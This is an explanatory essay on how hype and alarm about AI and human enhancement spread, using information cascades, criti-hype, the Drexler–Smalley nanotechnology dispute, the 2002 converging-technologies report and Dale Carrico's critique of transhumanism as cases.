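# How hype and extreme rhetoric about AI and human enhancement spread and shape debate

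## What hype is and how a claim about technology gains attention

Hype is the promotion of a hopeful or fearful claim about a technology beyond what the evidence offered for it supports. Artificial intelligence (AI) and the biological enhancement of human beings have both attracted a great deal of it. Since the 1980s, small circles of engineers, philosophers and writers have predicted machines more intelligent than any person, and people who live far longer and think far better than anyone does now. Some of these predictions spread to newspapers, then to boardrooms and parliaments, and changed what scientists and the public argue about. Critics have disagreed over whether to criticize the language and motives behind the predictions or to test whether they are true.

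Scholars define hype in several ways. The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, treats it as a failure of communication, distinct from fraud such as the blood-testing company Theranos's fabricated claims about what its machines could do. Her example of hype is a 2016 Washington Post story about a Stanford trial of stem cells in stroke patients, with a headline about a patient who could walk again. The article stated that the trial had only eighteen patients and tested only safety. Six of the patients suffered serious adverse effects. Almost nothing in the story was strictly false, but a reader without training would come away believing that the treatment worked.

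Intemann limits the word "hype" to exaggerated benefits. Exaggerated dangers work in much the same way, and some researchers study the two together. *The hype effect*, an experiment with 622 Americans, varied both how strongly AI news videos exaggerated and whether the outcome they showed was good or bad. Intemann also points out that to call something an exaggeration, a critic must first decide how much evidence would have been enough, and for which audience. People can reasonably disagree about that.

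Calling a claim hype doesn't show whether it is true. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, was killed above a Manhattan street by a line that should have carried only low voltage. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, was then campaigning to ban its rival, alternating current. The danger was real, but Edison exaggerated it; properly insulated alternating current now runs into almost every home. Sober forecasts can also be wrong. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey estimated for the telephone company AT&T that fewer than a million mobile phones would be in use by 2000. By then the United States alone had more than 100 million subscribers.

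### Enhanced people and superintelligent machines

Transhumanism is a movement that advocates using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957. The present movement formed in the late 1980s and 1990s, largely in California and on internet mailing lists. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give it academic standing.

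Human enhancement, which transhumanists want for the body and brain, is the use of biology or technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range, rather than to treat disease. For example, growth hormone is a treatment for a child whose body makes too little of it, but an enhancement for a healthy child whose parents want the child to be taller. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A vaccine gives healthy people an immunity they were not born with, yet few people call it enhancement. This ambiguity lets a promoter describe enhancement as treatment, or treatment as enhancement.

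A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In the best-known extension of the idea, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a less capable system that can do the whole range of human intellectual tasks about as well as people do.

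An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if civilisation recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might. Bostrom, who had helped to found the transhumanist association, set out the concept in 2002. The transhumanist hope of remaking humanity and the fear of losing it overlap because both assume that very powerful technology is coming, and much of the dispute over hype is about that assumption.

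### How promises gather money and allies

A laboratory with no product has to raise money mainly on expectations of what it will produce. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, the sociologists Nik Brown and Mike Michael (2003) proposed that scholars study how people use the future in the present to raise money and coordinate work, rather than try to predict it. Researchers in their field, the sociology of expectations, describe a sequence that begins when someone promises that a technology will achieve something important. The promise draws attention and gives funders a reason to pay. Researchers move towards the money, and once they have built careers on the promise, they have their own reasons to repeat it. The money also buys equipment and years of skilled work, so the promise may help bring about part of what its promoters first described.

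Brown and Michael warn against confusing a represented future with an actual one, and call the past "littered with failed futures". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human surgery, which had run into two difficulties. Pig tissue differs enough from human tissue for the body to reject it, yet is similar enough that a pig virus could cross over. Twenty years later, in 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient, with gene edits aimed at both problems. Dismissing the idea as a failed future would have been premature, though anyone who trusted the early timetables would have waited decades. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, describes the common pattern as early hype "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes", which leaves open whether the technology arrives at all.

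Vague promises last longer than precise ones. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) contrasts insulin, whose makers promised one definite thing and could plainly fail at it, with technologies described so loosely that their promoters can change the promise after a disappointment. He uses "deep hype" for the extreme case, in which promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date and nobody can check the claim in the present. His example is AGI, and he ties its promotion to venture capital, whose investors back companies long before they make a profit and fear missing the one that succeeds. This account explains well why investment continues, but it is less useful for deciding whether to believe the promises. A promise that cannot be checked now may still be true, and a promoter who attaches a date or a measurable test to it loses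 the protection of vagueness.

Fear can attract resources, as hope does. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on nonprofits and grants urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. People trained with this money found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The spending seems to have had much less effect on the general public. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. By 2026 the advocates had turned to social video to try to win over the public.

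Researchers are one source of exaggeration. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Savannah Thais, 2024) describes a loop in which technical work, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another, so an overestimate in any of them can spread to the others.

### How a belief spreads by repetition

Money explains why promoters keep talking, but it explains less well why people with nothing invested come to believe them. These people do so partly because it is often sensible to copy others.

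Suppose a company announces a new machine and investors must decide, one after another, whether to back it. Before the announcement, the machine is as likely to work as not. Each investor runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and can see what earlier investors decided but not what their tests showed.

The first investor follows her test. The second follows his too, assuming he trusts his own result when it contradicts her choice and the evidence is even. If both invest and the third investor's test is negative, she infers that the first two had positive results. The count is then two to one in favour, and the odds that the machine works are also two to one, so she invests despite her own test. The fourth investor learns nothing from her decision, since she would have invested whatever her test showed, and so is in the same position she was. Everyone from then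 on invests as well. Economists call this an information cascade.

Investors who watch each other can easily settle on the wrong answer. If the machine does not work, the first two tests are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, the two results cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the investors lock into the wrong answer is therefore 1/9 divided by 5/9, or one in five. A thousand investors would almost never be wrong if they pooled their tests, but when they watch each other they are wrong a fifth of the time, and they look equally unanimous whether they are right or wrong. Their agreement is also easy to break. If somebody publishes one negative test, the next investor who gets a negative result faces an even count and can refuse to invest.

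Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combined this model with two other observations. Psychologists had found that people judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. People also often profess a belief because they would lose approval by dissenting. This produces a reputational cascade, in which each public endorsement makes disagreeing more damaging to a person's reputation. Together these produce an availability cascade, in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein called people who set out to start one, for selfish or unselfish reasons, "availability entrepreneurs".

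Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. The old canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began printing residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in basements at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency judged to be no threat. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the coverage, went door to door and built a protest movement. To stay in the news, she and her neighbours decided to take coffins to the state capitol. New York declared a health emergency that August, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage and disease reached Congress in 1979, and anyone who questioned them risked fierce criticism. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a leaked study, not yet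 reviewed by other scientists, had found chromosome damage in eleven of thirty-six residents. Later reviewers discredited all of this research. By then Congress had passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody ever proved a significant risk at Love Canal, which does not mean the area was safe. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1983 that the available data could not show whether it was safe or unsafe. The case does show that public alarm ran far ahead of the evidence, which is enough for their purpose. They also grant that campaigns of this kind often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems, and they list the struggle for black civil rights among the movements in which cascades played a part. In a footnote, they admit that they opened with a vivid story to exploit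 the reader's availability heuristic.

Politicians face a similar pressure. Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, a libertarian think tank in Michigan, observed in the 1990s that at any moment only some of the possible positions on an issue are safe for a politician to hold. That range is called the Overton window, and it shifts as fringe ideas become familiar. The concept doesn't explain what moves the window, but a cascade is one possible cause. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, used both ideas to explain why a resignation post of September 2026 spread so much further than similar warnings before it. He cautions that any cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. A claim's reach is therefore not evidence for or against it. In the investors' case, four in five cascades settle on the right answer.

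### Critical hype

If repetition makes a claim more plausible, a critic who repeats it to condemn it may be helping the people who made it. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made this charge in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He gave the name "criti-hype", or critical hype, to criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated account of a technology but replaces the benefits with dangers. In a passage that Doug Belshaw reprints in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel writes that such critics "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." He particularly blames academics, because since the 1990s many have won grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another and so have an interest in making each seem momentous.

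Two of Vinsel's examples concern social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes companies that harvest personal data to predict and steer behaviour. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), former technology employees warn of the same power, and an actor plays the algorithm that influences a teenage boy. Vinsel complains that both treat the companies' sales pitch to advertisers as a description of what the products do.

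The writer Cory Doctorow answered Zuboff in a short 2020 book that, according to Boing Boing (2020), blamed the harm on monopoly power rather than any ability to brainwash. In April 2022 he used Vinsel's term in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, where he cited two cases. When Facebook encouraged 61 million users to vote in an American election, about 280,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home turned out, less than half of one per cent. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. These figures are evidence against mind control, but weaker evidence against milder influence, since the election experiment tested a brief intervention and Doctorow himself notes that 280,000 votes in a single state could have decided some close races. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The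 Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argued that surveillance and monopoly are both harmful in their own right.

Accepting a seller's account of a technology can also distort law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A rule written to address that fear would do little for a job applicant misjudged by the actual software, which is unreliable. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act had a similar fault. They focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners drew attention to harms that were already occurring.

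However, Vinsel's argument does not account for cases where the seller is telling the truth and the technology is dangerous. A firm that boasts of finding one face among thousands may be able to do it, in which case an alarmed critic who repeats the boast is right. The critic agrees with the seller about what the technology can do whether or not the boast is true, so the only way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the technology works as claimed. The LessWrong post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their …* makes a related point about AI, arguing that the warnings cannot have originated in today's leading AI companies' interest in sounding powerful because people were warning of the danger before those companies existed. This removes one reason to dismiss the warnings but does not give a reason to believe them.

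In a 2024 follow-up, Vinsel advised researchers to start with people's present suffering and work back to whatever technology is involved. In the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education scholar Neil Selwyn said the advice suited his own field, where scholars had written at length about emotion-reading headbands that hardly any school used. He granted that there is also some value in paying attention to future technologies. The advice is more difficult to apply to existential risk, because researchers can't start with present suffering when the harm hasn't happened yet, and nobody would be left to study it afterward.

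Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object from the opposite direction in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They argue that a product can do harm whether or not it works. An employer can hold down wages by threatening to replace staff with a mediocre program, and a government that scans social media for grounds to cancel visas frightens people even more when its software makes mistakes. In their view, exposing the exaggeration does not remove the harm. They also observe that calling something "hype" is essentially a technical accusation that a machine cannot do what someone promised.

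### Criticism of the language and criticism of the claim

Criticism throughout the debate divides into two kinds. Rhetorical criticism examines a claim's language, origins and social effects, and the motives behind it, while technical criticism examines the claim's evidence, models and assumptions to judge whether it is true or feasible.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is rhetorical in this sense, because it traces how words borrowed from human psychology help create the misperceptions on which AI hype depends. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is technical, because it faults the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for offering parables instead of a theory that data could refute. Many critics make both kinds of criticism at once. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated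 claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. Calling the claims unsubstantiated is a technical criticism. She also said that the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour, which is a rhetorical criticism and could hold even if the companies' claims were sound.

The two kinds of criticism need different evidence, and succeeding at one does not accomplish the other. Showing in 1889 that Edison stood to gain from frightening people about alternating current would not have made the wires any safer. In 1980 a panel of experts reviewed the science on Love Canal and endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but their review had no appreciable effect on what happened next. The rhetorician Dale Carrico and his transhumanist opponents argued for years about which kind of criticism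 deserves an answer first.

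## Molecular nanotechnology and the 2002 US report on improving human performance

Molecular nanotechnology drew both kinds of criticism, and enough time has passed to check most of what its promoters and critics predicted. The idea came mainly from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Within twenty years the US government was spending more than a billion dollars a year on "nanotechnology", and newspapers had warned that tiny robots might consume the planet. By then many of the scientists who received the money did not want to be associated with Drexler's machines.

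### Machines that build by placing molecules

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients, which collide at random until some of them react. Drexler proposed a "molecular assembler" that would instead carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the object under construction and hold it there until a bond formed. A computer would direct every step. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, wrote that Drexler expected products perfect to the atom and made without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system.

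Drexler took the basic idea from a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman wondered what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Feynman did not propose rebuilding the human body this way. In *Health beyond the carbon barrier*, Farman (2019) traces that ambition to L-5, a group of West Coast space enthusiasts where Drexler encountered cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Drexler made cryonics and cell repair important parts of his book, then co-founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for nanotechnology.

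A single assembler would handle too little matter at a time to ever finish anything visible, so in 1986 Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. He imagined one that copied itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if their raw material had not run out long before. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that the raw material was worrying because Drexler's machines consisted mostly of diamond, which is carbon, and they could get carbon from sugar, wood or people. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as grey goo.

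*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses the more exact name "global ecophagy" for "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living environment. In 2000 the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas calculated one limit on it. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it gives off heat, so a fast outbreak would noticeably warm its surroundings. An outbreak slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would take around twenty months, which might leave time to respond. Freitas believed in the technology, and his calculation is useful technical criticism because he takes the scenario as given and tests one number in it, but newspapers paid it little attention.

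### Grey goo reaches the public

For its first fourteen years, grey goo was mostly a topic for enthusiasts. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger audience in April 2000 with a long essay in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. He quoted Drexler's passage about the biosphere and judged the danger greater than Drexler had. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up certain lines of research, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as his model.

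Joy had no nanotechnology to sell, and he explains candidly how he changed his mind. He had raised the ethical issues at a conference in 1989, then stopped worrying when physicists persuaded him that the machines might never work. In the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This is the weakest step in the essay, because a molecule that can switch a current is a long way from a machine that can build another machine, and Joy says little about how to get from one to the other.

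Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm of nanomachines. In April 2003, it emerged that the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, wanted to meet scientists to discuss the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology (Times Higher Education, *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts*, 2003). spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003) lists the headlines that followed: "Charles fears science could kill life on earth" in *Scotland on Sunday* and, two days later, "Why Charles fears grey goo nightmare" in the *Guardian*. Anderson, Allan and colleagues found in *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (2005) that the prince's intervention was the main catalyst for British coverage over the next fifteen months.

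The Prince of Wales wrote in July 2004, in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction. He complained instead that only about 5 per cent of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions, and that nobody had settled who would bear the risks.

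Drexler was unhappy too. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, since fixed machinery in a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. The Institute of Physics announced it under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), although Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" from what people might do with the technology on purpose. He said he had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared that readers would be too taken with the benefits to consider the risks. Given a second chance, he would have picked a less catchy name and described from the start a factory no more mobile than a desktop printer.

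### What governments paid for

Officials kept the hopes for nanotechnology but left out the assembler, the machine that was supposed to fulfil them. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, and asked Congress for nearly $500 million. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells across, and added that some goals might take twenty years or more. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, was one of the programme's leading advocates. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Like Drexler, Smalley thought the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless, but he did not believe in assemblers.

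As funding grew, the term "nanotechnology" came to cover research on coatings, catalysts, electronics and drug delivery, and Drexler began calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had ordered a study of molecular manufacturing, but Congress changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly". According to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, the industry's spokesman, Mark Modzelewski, explained that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

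The New Atlantis (2004) answered that legislators thought they were investing in those notions and would have had little enthusiasm for stain-free trousers. If so, the industry was raising money on a promise it disowned. But it is difficult to establish what legislators privately believed, and competition with Japan and Europe gave them an ordinary reason to vote for the bill.

### The report on improving human performance

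Transhumanist hopes entered official documents more directly through a workshop in December 2001. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, and the Department of Commerce sponsored it. The resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, appeared in summer 2002. Its editors were Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser for nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the agency. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC for short) were merging, because all four would soon work on the same tiny building blocks of matter.

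The report's overview listed what this might achieve within ten or twenty years. Fast connections between brains and machines would change factory work and warfare. Human bodies would be more durable, easier to repair and more resistant to ageing, and people of all ages would learn faster. Scientists would control human genetics, an ambition that later returned in a narrower form as embryo selection, and society would reach a broad consensus on the ethics. By the end of the century there might be world peace. In later volumes of the series, quoted by Farman, contributors imagined a cell-sized supercomputer in every human body and warned that without such innovations "the future of civilization itself is in doubt".

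Bainbridge was a transhumanist. Farman places him among the early members and visitors of L-5, where Drexler had become interested in cryonics. Farman later found him testifying at a mock trial that the transhumanist group Terasem staged about the legal rights of an artificial intelligence. Farman concludes that the convergence programme "comes directly out of transhumanist interests and ideas". The report also reached the people who had started the conversation. By 11 July 2002, Davis (2002), in *ConvergingTechnologies*, had shared the link with the Extropians' transhumanist mailing list, having read only the titles so far.

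Bainbridge's beliefs help explain why a science agency published such a list, but Roco also had a research budget to justify, and the workshop drew on people from government, universities and industry. Bainbridge's beliefs also don't show that any item on the list was impossible. CNET reported at the time that critics doubted whether "such sci-fi promises" could ever come true, which was a more useful objection than pointing to his beliefs. Most of the promises came with no account of the intermediate steps, so a technical critic could test little except the dates.

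The European Commission asked its own expert group for a response, and in 2004 the group published *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*. The group accepted that the fields were converging but disagreed with Roco and Bainbridge about the purpose. Roco and Bainbridge had started from what the technologies might do to people, whereas the European group wanted governments to choose a public problem first and then bring together the disciplines to solve it, including the social sciences and humanities. It favoured engineering *for* the mind over engineering *of* the mind. A better search tool would be an example of the first, and an implant that enlarged a healthy person's memory an example of the second. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the group's rapporteur, who drafted the report, later turned this disagreement into a general argument about ethics.

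### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley had meanwhile attacked the assembler itself. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he responded to Feynman's remark that there was plenty of room at the bottom: "there's not that much room", as quoted by the Foresight Institute. He argued that a chemical reaction involves a cluster of neighbouring atoms, so a machine that controlled it completely would need a separate finger for each of them. The fingers are also made of atoms, and that many would not fit into a space a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not then be released.

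Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed it on 1 December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers, and that an assembler would work like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins). These bring whole molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

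Smalley apologized for any misrepresentation and changed his argument. He wrote that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need water, and could then make "meat and bone" but not steel, copper or silicon crystals. One that worked without water, he argued, would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler which of the two he meant. Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. In the 1980s the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents containing almost no water, although these enzymes still came from living things and did not make steel.

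Drexler's proposed factories would work without water or enzymes. Instead, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactants together in a controlled setting. He argued that most unwanted reactions could not occur because molecules would meet only where the machine put them. If a step still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the conditions or choose a different target.

Smalley responded to that last remark. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires the atoms to pass through a particular sequence of arrangements that pushing from outside does not control. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work was "anything but a very, very short list". He also wrote that, after a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, he had read thirty of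 their essays and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley more or less abandoned that objection. Smalley's question about the length of the list was much harder, and Drexler answered it with general principles and a reference to his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. An experiment could have done more than another letter to answer it. That same year, a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, without water or an enzyme. The list therefore had at least one entry, but one entry is compatible with Smalley's view.

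Each man also accused the other of harming the field. Smalley feared that talk of monsters would make nanotechnology lose public support, and Drexler replied that false claims of impossibility would cause a worse backlash.

### What the official inquiries concluded

The British government had responded to the row over the prince by commissioning a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, published on 29 July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. The working group found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and dealt with grey goo in an annex. The academies preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities it covered had only their tiny scale in common.

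The group worried most about manufactured nanoparticles, which can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. It called for urgent research and tighter regulation, and advised against releasing free nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more. The concern was reasonable. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring similar to what asbestos causes. A false story about a prince and grey goo had thus helped bring about a sensible inquiry into a real hazard, a kind of result that Kuran and Sunstein had allowed for in their account of cascades.

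Drexler had asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council produced something close to one in the study that Congress had renamed. The committee found that theorists could make calculations about such systems but could not reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates or speed, and it recommended experiments. It did not give Drexler the endorsement he wanted, but it also did not conclude, as Smalley had, that molecular manufacturing was impossible.

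### Nordmann's "if and then"

By this time philosophers had produced a small body of work on "nanoethics", much of it about enhanced people and machines that did not exist. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to the form of the arguments. A writer begins with a conditional, such as "if nanotechnology lets people live for centuries, then society will face a crisis over pensions, population and fairness". Because the crisis sounds serious, the writer asks readers to think about it now. By the end the "if" has been forgotten, and the discussion is about how to manage long lives as though they were on the way. In *Against nanoethics*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones, a sceptic about both molecular nanotechnology and transhumanism, called this shift the central rhetorical trick of speculative ethics.

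Nordmann blamed opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters, because a philosopher who condemns immortality as unnatural has also accepted that it is coming. Vinsel later made a similar complaint about critical hype. Nordmann added that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", and that people who use it on incredible futures have less left for developments already under way.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, replied in 2008 in the same journal, *NanoEthics*. She argued that if ethicists waited until a technology was certain, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they could still change course. She also denied that considering an unlikely outcome is automatically a poor use of attention. In ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the size of a harm is multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of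 a million deaths deserves as much weight as the certainty of a thousand deaths. On this view, attention should depend on how much is at stake and whether thinking about it now would help.

Roache's reply works only if somebody can defend the probability, and Nordmann's complaint is strongest on this point. If a scenario needs five independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance, its probability is one in thirty-two, yet a vivid description makes it feel much more likely. Roache could fairly answer that one in thirty-two is still plenty when the harm is extinction, but nobody in the nanotechnology debate had even that good an estimate. On the scarcity of attention, the British inquiry is evidence that concern about a remote danger can sometimes lead people to a nearer one. The technology assessment scholar Armin Grunwald later took the middle position that speculation has a place if those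 who do it examine how much anyone can know about the future in question and do not present the result as applied ethics.

### Where the technology stands

As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop nanofactory. The twenty years in Joy's forecast ended in 2020. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease, and most of that decade has passed. Chemists have made molecular machines, and three of them shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2016. In 2013 a group in Manchester built one that moved along a molecular track and joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took hours to add each amino acid, and it worked in liquid, much as Smalley said such a device would have to. None of this proves that Drexler's dry factories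 are impossible. Few laboratories have tried to build the parts, partly because the field's main funders decided early on that the idea was embarrassing.

The US initiative has spent more than $40 billion since 2001, supporting better catalysts, battery materials, coatings and electronics, and much basic science. The best-known nanoscale success in medicine is the tiny droplet of fat that carries the genetic instructions in mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, though it owes at least as much to older research on drug delivery. There has been less progress on the 2002 list of human improvements. Companies have connected computers to the brains of a small number of paralysed patients, who can move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. The implants treat people who have lost an ability, and no healthy person yet uses one to work faster in a factory.

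## The dispute between Dale Carrico and transhumanists over rhetoric and technical substance

Drexler and Smalley argued about whether a machine could build things molecule by molecule. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, was more interested in why people longed for such a machine and how that longing affected politics. From about 2007 he argued on his blog, Amor Mundi, that critics who addressed only the engineering had already conceded too much. Transhumanists replied that he had never shown them to be wrong. The dispute ran until about 2016, mostly in blog posts and comments, and was often rude.

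Carrico knew the people he was attacking. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank Bostrom co-founded, and he was friends with several transhumanists.

### Carrico's case against "superlative" technology talk

Carrico objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology, which he said had three aims: superintelligence, superlongevity (lives of many centuries) and superabundance (machines that make almost anything at almost no cost). In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched each aim to a traditional attribute of God: superintelligence to knowing everything, superlongevity to being able to do anything, and superabundance to perfect goodness. Theologians had never reconciled these attributes, since a being that can do anything can hardly know in advance everything it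 will do. Carrico thought the technological versions had inherited both the confusion and the emotional appeal.

He also thought each aim seemed plausible because it was tied to ordinary work. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), his fullest academic statement, describes how someone starts with a real problem, such as network security or access to medical care, and inflates it into a promise of godlike machines or endless life, which sounds scientific because the original problem was scientific.

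Carrico thought the talk was silly but still harmful. In a summary reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he gave three reasons for its influence. Rapid technical change already makes people afraid of being powerless and greedy for power, and superlative talk excites both feelings. It turns complicated developments into stories of apocalypse or immortality, which suit lazy journalists and overwrought readers. It also helps people in power, because they can claim to understand "accelerating" change better than the public and use that claim to avoid democratic control. He included existential risk under this last reason, as he thought it steered discussion towards huge, centrally run corporate and military projects, such as engineering the climate.

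Some enthusiasts had said that nobody need worry about water, because nanotechnology would let people pave the deserts with solar panels and use the electricity to desalinate seawater. A reader of the blog replied that access to water is mostly a political and economic problem, and that a plan to pave the deserts would fail its first environmental review. Carrico made a similar argument about poverty. He wrote that people already had the technical means to end it, but that greed, laziness and short-sightedness, which new machines would not cure, stood in the way.

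Carrico distrusted the word "enhancement" for a related reason. A school that drills its pupils for an exam may improve their marks but make them less curious. People disagree about whether that is an enhancement because they want different things from a school. A speaker who calls the drilling an enhancement ignores that disagreement. Carrico wanted the speaker to say who would benefit, what would be lost, and whose standards were being used. These are good questions to ask about any proposal for improving people, whether or not the proposed method works.

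Carrico argued that the three aims were not really aims. In 2009 Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, had adopted Carrico's mocking list as "a perfect summary of what we want and need", in a post excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*. Carrico replied on Amor Mundi that August that wanting to live for thousands of years has no definite effect on what anybody does, except to show which group the person belongs to. He compared such statements to a believer's resolution to be worthy of Paradise. He did not object to the pleasure of belonging they gave people, as long as nobody presented them as science or policy.

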